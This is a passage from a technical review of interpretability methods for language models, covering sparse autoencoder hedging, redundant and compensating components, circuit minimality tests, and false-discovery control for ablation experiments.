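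*A is for Absorption* (2024) tested for absorption with latents that track a word's first letter, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Making an SAE narrower reduces absorption but causes another problem, feature hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how an SAE with too few latents for two correlated features can lower its reconstruction error by mixing them.

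In one of their examples, an SAE has a single latent. Feature f₁ occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with f₂ in another 10%, f₂ never occurs alone, and their directions are at right angles. If the latent points exactly along f₁, the average squared error is 0.1, all of it from missing f₂. At an angle θ towards f₂, the error is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

This has a minimum of 0.07 at about 17 degrees. The best latent therefore mixes about 0.96 of f₁ with 0.29 of f₂. If the network's output depends only on f₂, steering this latent by one unit changes the output by 0.29, even though the latent looks like a detector for f₁.

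Penalizing activity does not prevent this mixing, because the latent is already active whenever f₂ occurs. In a simulation, a strong enough penalty did prevent it for features that were only positively correlated. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included f₂ with a negative sign, and a stronger penalty did not help.

Chanin and colleagues also measured hedging in SAEs for real language models by adding 64 latents, continuing the training and checking whether the old latents lost some of the new latents' directions. They subtracted the amount expected for random directions. Every SAE they tested, up to a width of 65,536, had some hedging, and it was much worse in narrow SAEs. In a separate test they added one latent, which came to respond to links to style sheets on web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute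 used mainly in such links.

In ordinary regression, adding a candidate predictor can change the other coefficients but not the measured values of the other variables. Adding a latent and retraining also changes those values. A hedged latent measures its feature imperfectly, so a proxy for that feature can keep a nonzero coefficient even when the latent is in the regression, as in the earlier calculation with a noisy driver.

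### Drivers in the reconstruction error

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct may also affect the output. Leask and colleagues measured this by replacing GPT-2's activations with reconstructions. Reconstructions from their narrowest SAE avoided 91.5% of the increase in prediction loss that zeroing the activations would cause, and those from the widest avoided 98.0%. The widest SAE had 128 times as many latents, but its reconstruction error was still 42% as large as the narrowest's.

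Even 2% of the loss could include everything the network needs for a rare task. The driver for that task would then be missing from the candidate list, and the full-model criterion could accept its proxies no matter how many inputs the researcher collected. Guo and colleagues partly avoid this problem by adding each edit to the original activation. This leaves the reconstruction error in place, so the rest of the network still receives what the SAE missed.

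A researcher could add the reconstruction error to the candidate list. The list would then describe the activation completely, but adding the error would create exact dependence between the candidates.

### When the other features determine a feature

If the other candidates determine a feature's value exactly, the feature cannot vary once they are fixed. It is then independent of every output given the others, so the conditional-independence form of the full-model null hypothesis holds for it, even if the network depends entirely on that feature.

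For example, suppose a list contains x and x², and the output equals x². Given x, x² is fixed, so x² is null. Given x², the sign of x doesn't affect the output, so x is null too. Selecting either feature would therefore be a false discovery, even though editing x² changes the output. The linear version of the criterion gives x a coefficient of 0 and x² a coefficient of 1, so it accepts x². It fails only when the features are linearly dependent, because the coefficients are then not unique.

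Features in a network can easily be exactly dependent, because every activation is a fixed function of the input. All the activations in one layer determine everything in later layers, so any later feature is null if the list also includes all of those activations. Within one layer of GPT-2, an SAE may compute many thousands of latents from 768 activations. If latents were weighted sums of the activations, 768 of them would normally be enough to recover the activations and therefore every other latent.

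Sparsity prevents most of this. In the SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained, only about 35 to 44 latents were active on a typical input. Each active latent gives one equation for the 768 activations, but an inactive latent shows only that its weighted sum was below a cut-off. With 43 active latents, 725 dimensions remain free within the limits that the inactive latents set, so another latent may still be able to vary.

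Latents can be exactly dependent even when they are sparse. In a TopK SAE with exactly k active latents, any latent must be zero whenever k others are active. The coloured shapes are a clearer example. Suppose each input contains one coloured shape or none, and a dictionary has three colour latents and three shape latents. If a shape is present and is neither red nor green, it must be blue. The other five latents therefore determine the blue latent, which is null even when the output depends only on blue. In the dictionary of nine combinations, the other eight latents have the same values for a blue square as for an empty input, so the blue-square latent is a true discovery.

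Adding the reconstruction error to the list of predictors removes even the freedom to vary that sparsity leaves each latent. The other latents and the error together determine the whole activation except for one latent's contribution. The value of any other active latent normally determines that contribution too, because its encoder reads the same activation. Adding the error to account for missing drivers can therefore make nearly every latent null.

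The definition is even less useful for text if taken literally. There are finitely many texts of a given length, so the other latents, recorded at full precision, would usually determine the exact text and therefore the value of any remaining latent. Knockoffs on SAE latents avoid this problem by treating the latents as if they had a continuous distribution, such as the Gaussian that Enkhbayar used. Whether a latent is null then depends partly on that approximation.

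The selected-model criterion avoids the problem when the procedure does not select the features that determine a latent. If the procedure selects only the blue latent, its coefficient is 1 and it counts as correct. The problem returns if the procedure selects all six.

### Unlimited inputs, no noise and direct edits

A medical study may be limited to a few hundred patients, but someone studying a language model can usually generate as much text as the computing budget allows. The extra text helps with correlated features, because about ten times as many inputs make up for a correlation of 0.95, and about fifty times as many for a correlation of 0.99. It also helps with rare latents, since a latent that is active on 0.18% of tokens is active about 1,800 times in a million. Human labels are harder to collect in large numbers, which is another reason to use the network's own output as the response.

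That output need not contain noise either. With fixed weights and no random sampling of words, the same input gives the same output, apart from small rounding differences. A linear regression will still have residuals because the network is not linear, but the best linear approximation can be estimated more precisely as the number of inputs grows.

More data cannot settle which definition to use. The film-review example has no sampling error, yet the two criteria still give different results when only the proxy is selected. With enough inputs, a stepwise search could select the right member of a correlated pair, but a researcher who wants a short list of predictors may be satisfied with the wrong one.

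An experimenter can also choose inputs that break a correlation, for example by writing reviews full of praise with no exclamation marks. This changes how the features vary together without changing the network. Such inputs may be hard to find for features deep inside a network, but the experimenter can then edit one feature directly.

Edits also depend less on the dictionary. If an experimenter adds a particular vector to a layer and measures the change in output, the result is the same regardless of how many other latents the SAE has. But the full-model coefficient of the latent with that direction could change whenever another latent is added or removed. The SAE still influences which vectors the experimenter tries, and an ablation also depends on the encoder, which determines how much of the direction to remove on each input.

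### Finding the right direction without the right activity

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested how well a latent's direction predicts the effect of editing that latent. The main experiments use a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into eight activations and learns to represent 22 of them well. Because the true features are known, Bal could check whether an SAE with 128 latents had found them. A feature counted as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some latent's decoder direction was at least 0.90.

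Bal then presented each feature on its own, recorded whether the matching latent was active, and ablated that latent. Ablating a latent that was never active could have no effect, and Bal called such latents "causally inert". The table shows results from the final, repeatable version of the toy experiment and from a test on a published SAE for GPT-2.

| SAE | Features or concepts recovered | Recovered, but matching latent never active |
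|---|---|---|
| Toy network, k = 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| Toy network, k = 13 (deliberately worse) | 18 of 22 | 3 |
| GPT-2, one layer, similarity of at least 0.5 | 7 of 83 | 1 |

The abstract gives a much higher figure, stating that up to 77% of recovered features are inert in the worse SAE. This comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the 22 best matches were never active. Only one of those 17 had passed the 0.90 threshold, so the other 16 did not count as recovered by the paper's own standard.

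The five latents in the toy network were inactive because the network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. A latent cannot be negative, so it was active for one feature and zero for the other. It matched both almost perfectly when the sign was ignored. Checking the sign would have revealed the mismatch without any edits.

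"Inert" is also a misleading name for these latents. When Bal steered along the negative of each latent's direction, the intended feature changed 143 to 310 times as much as the other features did on average. A monitor that relied on the latent's activity would miss the feature, but steering along the same direction could still produce it effectively. A latent can therefore seem unimportant when ablated but important when used for steering.

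The experiment is small, with one training run for each SAE in the final version. The exact counts depended on the computer because one feature was very close to the threshold. In a Windows version of the same software, the worse SAE recovered 19 features, four of them with inactive latents.

The GPT-2 result is weaker still. Bal estimated each concept's direction from eight sentences that expressed it and eight that did not, and recorded activity only at the last token, so a latent that responded only earlier in the sentence would have counted as inactive. With one such case among seven, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from below 1% to almost 60%.

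## Redundant features and tests relative to a chosen set

An ablation measures an effect directly, so it doesn't need the assumptions required to interpret a regression coefficient as an effect. But the effect of removing a feature still depends on which other features are working. When two features do the same job, removing either one alone may change nothing.

### Two identical features

Suppose a network marks a film review as positive when either of two features is active, and both respond to words of praise. Call the features a and b, let each equal 0 or 1, and let the output be

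y = max(a, b)

The two features are equal on every natural review. On a review that contains praise, edits have these effects:

| Edit | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate both, then restore a | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating either feature alone in the intact network suggests that neither matters, although together they produce the whole output. The full-model criterion, in its conditional-independence form, gives the same result, because a adds no information once b is known and b adds none once a is known.

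The selected-model criterion, which compares a feature only with the other selected ones, also has an ablation counterpart. The experimenter keeps a chosen set intact, ablates everything else, and then ablates one member of the set. If the retained set is {a}, ablating a takes the output from 1 to 0, so a passes. If the set is {a, b}, neither passes, because either one alone keeps the output at 1. The regression version is slightly more lenient, because the rule that G'Sell and colleagues use for exact duplicates counts one of the two as a true selection and the other as a false one.

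### Where the comparison with regression breaks down

Ablating features from the intact network matches the full-model criterion when the output takes the maximum of the features, but not when it adds them. With y = a + b, ablating either feature lowers the output from 2 to 1, so both pass the ablation test. Both still fail the full-model criterion, which tests conditional independence, because each feature determines the other. The results differ because the criterion tests for redundant information and ablation tests for redundant function.

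The two can also disagree in the other direction. In a variant of the y = max(a, b) example, the features differ on 5% of reviews. Each is active on half of the reviews and is the only active one on 2.5%. A linear regression of the output on both features gives each a coefficient of exactly 0.5, so both are true selections under the full-model criterion. But ablating a when it is active lowers the output by only 0.05 on average, because b is nearly always active too.

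Ablation gives a smaller effect than the coefficient because it only tests inputs where feature a is active. Switching a on when it is off raises the output by 0.95 on average. The coefficient of 0.5 is the average of this effect and the ablation effect.

The set-relative ablation test is the counterpart of the selected-model criterion, but it rejects proxies. In the original film-review network, where y = x₁, suppose the experimenter retains only the exclamation marks, x₂. With x₁ ablated, the output is constant, so ablating x₂ changes nothing and x₂ fails the test. The selected-model criterion accepts x₂ because x₂ is associated with x₁, but ablating x₁ breaks that association. The ablation test can therefore accept one of two duplicates without also accepting proxies, which helps anyone who plans to edit the network.

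### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers call the first example overdetermination, which means that several causes are present and each is sufficient for the effect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time identifies neither as a cause.

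Mueller distinguishes simultaneous causes from preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it only if hers had missed. In a network, a preempted cause is a backup that contributes little until something disables the main component. An experimenter can look for backups by removing the components already found and retesting the rest. Simultaneous causes are harder to find because the first round of tests doesn't identify any of them to remove.

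It is unclear how often exact overdetermination occurs in language models. In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model and noted that similar components usually add their effects, so each makes a measurable contribution. But two features with different roles can be redundant on a narrow set of prompts. For example, a feature that detects geography and one that detects politics may promote country names equally well in a test about capitals, though more varied prompts would distinguish them.

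Mueller also recommends both activating features that are off and ablating features that are on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a proof for the two-feature case that shows why activating features helps. If an explanation only has to reproduce the network's normal output, then {a}, {b} and {a, b} all succeed. Preferring the smallest explanation leaves {a} and {b} tied, and no rule that treats the two alike can choose between them. Setting a to 1 on a review without praise rules out {b}, because the network outputs 1 but {b} predicts 0. Only {a, b} predicts the result of every such edit.

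Researchers often do something similar by copying activations between runs on two inputs. In noising, they run the network on a normal input and replace an activation with its value from an altered input. In denoising, they run it on the altered input and restore an activation from the normal one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses both methods using logic gates. Denoising can recover every input to an OR gate, such as max(a, b), but noising can't. For an AND gate, whose output needs both inputs, noising can recover them all and denoising can't. Most methods for finding circuits, the subnetworks said to perform a task, rely on noising.

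Ablating and restoring features one at a time can still miss a relevant feature when gates are combined. Suppose the output is min(max(a, b), c), so that it requires c and at least one of a and b. Ablating a from the intact network doesn't change the output because b remains, and restoring a alone when all three features are off doesn't change it because c is missing. The experimenter can detect a's effect only by editing a together with another feature.

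### Compensation after ablation

The best-known example of redundancy in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the network's raw score for the right name minus its score for the other name. Three attention heads, units that move information between positions in the text, seemed to do most of the final copying of the name. When all three were disabled at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential of these "backup name movers".

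They suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and could lead the network to develop redundant parts. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a language model trained without dropout. When they ablated an attention layer, a later one increased its effect on the output. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, though it may still contribute.

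It is less clear what the compensating parts were doing before the ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) examined how neurons in a model's last layer responded when an attention head was ablated. Roughly 60% barely changed, and the rest changed by varying amounts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a small group of strongly responding neurons was one of several mechanisms by which the model compensates.

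Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a single explanation. On their account, the compensating parts are counterweights that already push against the main component in the normal network, and ablation removes what they were pushing against. They tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. They then measured each later direction's contribution to the correct verdict and fitted

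contribution = own + γλ

If a component switched on only in an emergency, its contribution would stay flat as the dose changed and then rise. A counterweight's contribution should instead follow a straight line with a negative slope γ. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero at an FDR of 5%. The slope was negative for 52 of these, and the other 16 reinforced the main signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted contributions at intermediate doses well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

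This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these directions. It doesn't show how common counterweights are, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They also acknowledge that the intermediate doses can't rule out other smooth curves, and the response levelled off when the edit went past the opposite statement's value.

A counterweight can still look irrelevant in the normal network. If own is 1 and γ is −1, its contribution is 0 at the normal dose, 1 when the signal is gone and 2 when the signal is reversed. Ablating this direction alone would have no effect, as with a true backup that had not yet switched on. The main component would also look weaker than it is, because ablating it would raise the counterweight's contribution, which would offset part of the damage.

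### Removing a chosen set first

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this problem into a search method. The researcher supplies a set S of components already known to matter. Each remaining component u then gets the score

size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S in place

In the example with two identical features, if S is {a}, b scores 1 − 0 = 1 and an irrelevant feature scores 0. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact network can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Subtracting the effect in the intact network also keeps the method from rediscovering components that matter whether or not S is present.

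The method was tested on GPT-2 small by removing the three main name mover heads and ranking the other 141 heads. A randomly chosen documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The figure was 67% for the best score from the intact network and 76% for measuring effects only after the removal. The result also depended on which heads were removed, since removing other sets of three that did similar damage gave about 40%, no better than chance.

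The benchmark favours this method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads by removing the same three heads and seeing which others became influential. In a more independent experiment, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but froze the method's highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond. The logit difference then fell sharply, which suggests that those heads were carrying out the repair.

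Other components do not always compensate when a circuit is removed. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a circuit that represents whether something is alive, then searching again, did not uncover a strong replacement. This kind of search can miss a weak or scattered backup, but it tests for more than single ablations do.

### A formal test for unnecessary edges

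Before these methods, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had developed an early set of formal tests for circuits. They describe a circuit by its edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. Their minimality test asks whether a proposed circuit C contains edges it could do without. For each edge e, it measures the average change in the task score when e is removed:

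δ(e, C) = E|score of C − score of C without e|

Everything outside the circuit is already disabled, so this test is relative to a chosen set in the same way as the selected-model criterion.

The difficulty is deciding how small a change must be before the edge counts as unnecessary. Shi and colleagues build a reference from "inflated" circuits:

1. Add a random path to the circuit, with at least one new edge. The test assumes that this path does nothing useful.
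2. Remove one of the new edges and record the change in score.
3. Repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit.
4. Compare the change from removing a real edge with these reference changes.

The null hypothesis is that the real edge has a larger effect than over 90% of the added edges. Rejecting it flags the real edge as unnecessary. With m edges to test, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each from 0.05 to 0.05/m, which keeps the probability of wrongly flagging one or more edges at or below 0.05.

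The correction reduces power only slightly here because random paths are easy to generate. With 1,000 of them, a test of one edge flags it if its effect exceeds fewer than about 88% of the reference effects. With 100 edges, the cut-off falls only to about 87%. But the correction controls a different error from the one in feature selection. A discovery here is an edge flagged as unnecessary, so a false discovery is a useful edge that someone might delete. Controlling that error doesn't limit the share of useless edges left in the circuit.

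Two further tests check whether the circuit performs as well as the whole network (equivalence) and whether removing it leaves nothing related to the network's performance (independence). Shi and colleagues applied all three tests to six circuits. Two were synthetic circuits built by hand into small networks, and researchers had found the other four in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
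|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming variables in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing a range of years) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The four circuits from trained models were still far better than random subnetworks of suitable size, but some contained many unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness (agreement with the whole network). Passing the minimality test did not guarantee that every edge was important. The docstring circuit passed even though they could remove a few of its edges without harm, because the random edges in its reference had effects of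 almost zero, so an edge could exceed them while contributing very little.

Redundancy makes the minimality and independence tests conflict. In the network with output max(a, b), no circuit passes both. The circuit {a} passes minimality but fails independence, because b still does the whole task when a is removed. Adding b gives a circuit that passes independence but fails minimality, because each feature looks unnecessary while the other is present. Deleting every feature that the minimality test flags in {a, b} would delete the entire mechanism.

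### Minimality over subsets

Wang and colleagues had already proposed a definition that allows for redundancy. A component v is necessary if there is some set K of other components in the circuit for which removing v matters once K is gone:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large

where F is the average logit difference. For feature a in the circuit {a, b}, choosing K = {b} gives a difference of 1. Both features therefore count as necessary, and the circuit is minimal. They pair this with a completeness requirement: for every K inside the circuit, the circuit and the whole network should behave alike after losing K. The circuit {a} fails this, because removing a leaves the circuit with nothing while the network still has b.

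By this definition, every head in the indirect-object circuit was necessary, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. Shi and colleagues found that the circuit is not minimal, which doesn't contradict this result because they tested edges instead of heads and removed each edge with the rest of the circuit in place.

Under the subset definition, each component in a circuit of 20 has 524,288 possible sets K, so researchers can try only some of them. If they search for the K that makes v look most important, they can also mistake noise for an effect unless they measure the effect again on new prompts. In tests of completeness, random sets and sets of heads with the same role revealed no serious gaps, but a greedy search found sets for which the circuit and the network differed by up to 87% of the original logit difference.

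Removing components one at a time can also make useless ones look necessary. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with the exclusive-or operation, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. If a circuit applies it to three components with values x₂, x₁ and x₁, the two copies of x₁ cancel and the output is x₂. Removing either copy alone changes the output, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues call the three-component circuit locally minimal, because no single component can be removed without changing its behaviour. They call a circuit subset-minimal only if no set of components, of any size, can be removed without changing its behaviour.

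The difference matters in practice, at least for small circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a training method that concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges. In exhaustive tests of 19 of the resulting circuits, 11 had no smaller faithful subset. Most of the others had one to three unnecessary edges, but the worst had 12 edges when 3 were enough. Even the strictest definition, which requires the smallest of all faithful circuits, would not settle the choice between {a} and {b}.

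### False discovery control for ablations

Circuit tests usually examine a few dozen components, while SAEs have thousands of latents. Enkhbayar pointed out that measuring the effects of edits doesn't by itself solve the multiple-testing problem. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) addresses this problem by testing whether each latent is necessary and controlling the FDR across the tests.

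The method uses e-values, which work like the winnings from a fair bet. The experimenter starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each prompt that ablating the latent will harm the output. If the latent is not necessary, the expected winnings never exceed 1, so large winnings are evidence that it is necessary. The experimenter can check the winnings after every prompt and stop at any time without inflating the error rate.

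To choose among K latents with a target FDR of q, the e-BH procedure selects the R latents with the largest e-values, where R is the largest number for which each of them is at least

K / (qR)

With 89 candidates and a target of 5%, a latent selected alone would need an e-value of at least 1,780, while six selected together would each need at least about 297.

The guarantee holds however the tests depend on each other. Each false selection adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion. Its e-value is at least K/(qR), so 1/R is at most q/K times the e-value. The expected e-value of an unnecessary latent is at most 1, so each adds at most q/K on average, and all K together add at most q. Expected values add up whether or not the tests are independent. This is useful for latents because their ablation effects are likely to be related when measured on the same prompts.

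On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Khera's procedure selected six of 89 candidate latents at a target false discovery rate of 5%. Five of the six had published descriptions that fit the task. Knockoffs based on a Gaussian approximation selected none of the candidates.

The comparison is limited evidence about power, because the two methods test different hypotheses and knockoffs have little power among near-duplicates. At a 5% target, knockoff+ also has to select at least 20 variables or none, so it would select none if only six were detectable. Khera's method has a clearer advantage in how its selections can be interpreted, because it counts a proxy as a false selection even if the proxy's driver is missing from the list. Neither regression criterion can ensure this.

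A necessity test can still miss redundant drivers, however much data it uses. If two latents behave like a and b, ablating either one alone leaves the output unchanged on every prompt, so neither e-value grows. The FDR guarantee still holds, because failing to select a driver is not a false discovery. The 83 unselected latents could therefore include irrelevant latents, drivers with weak effects, and redundant drivers. Guo and colleagues add that ablation alone does not test the effects of other edits, such as steering.

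One remedy would be to test pairs of latents for a joint effect larger than the sum of their separate effects. For a and b, this excess is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. With 89 latents there are 3,916 pairs, so the e-value needed for a single selection rises from 1,780 to 78,320. E-values multiply from prompt to prompt, so if they grow at a steady rate, each test needs only about 1.5 times as many prompts. Most of the added work comes from running 44 times as many tests. Testing pairs would still miss a driver with two spare copies.

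### Choosing interventions adaptively

Since nobody can test every combination, researchers naturally concentrate on the ones that look promising. This biases a simple average of the results. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, corrects for it by fixing two things in advance: the inputs that the claim covers, and a target distribution over interventions. The experimenter may then sample some interventions more often than the target does, provided that each result gets the weight

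target probability / actual sampling probability

Suppose tests drawn from the target distribution ablate a alone, b alone or both, each a third of the time. Only the joint ablation causes a failure, so the true failure rate is 1/3. An experimenter who notices this might draw 70% of the tests from the target distribution and use the other 30% for the joint ablation. The joint ablation then makes up 53% of the tests, which is also the unweighted failure rate. Its correct weight is 0.333/0.533, or 0.625, which brings the estimate back to 1/3. Always drawing some tests from the target distribution keeps the weights from becoming very large.

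Asiaee combines the weights with confidence intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter looks at the results. One version uses the same betting idea as e-values. On the indirect-object task, Asiaee altered the names in the prompt and then restored parts of the circuit in GPT-2 small. The betting version took 102 tests to show that 13 heads recovered at least 90% of the normal behaviour, compared with 1,875 for a standard bound.

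Restoring three name-mover heads recovered about 96%. Wang and colleagues had found that disabling the three name movers caused a drop of only 5%. The prompts and edits differ between the two studies, but together the results look like max(a, b) on a larger scale, with the heads nearly sufficient for the behaviour but barely necessary.

Adaptive sampling did not always reduce the number of tests. In an experiment on handwritten digits, it needed 131 tests to confirm a high level of agreement, while ordinary sampling needed 64. Asiaee found adaptive sampling more useful for discovering failures. In the same experiment, agreement depended heavily on the target distribution. A simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

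The weights correct for adaptive sampling only if the claim stays fixed. A researcher who tries many sets S and reports the one that shows the strongest backup has also chosen the claim after seeing the data. This requires either correcting for all the sets tried or testing the chosen set on a fresh sample of prompts. The target distribution matters just as much. If it included only single ablations, the method could certify with high confidence that ablating a or b alone has no effect, but the estimate would leave out their joint effect.
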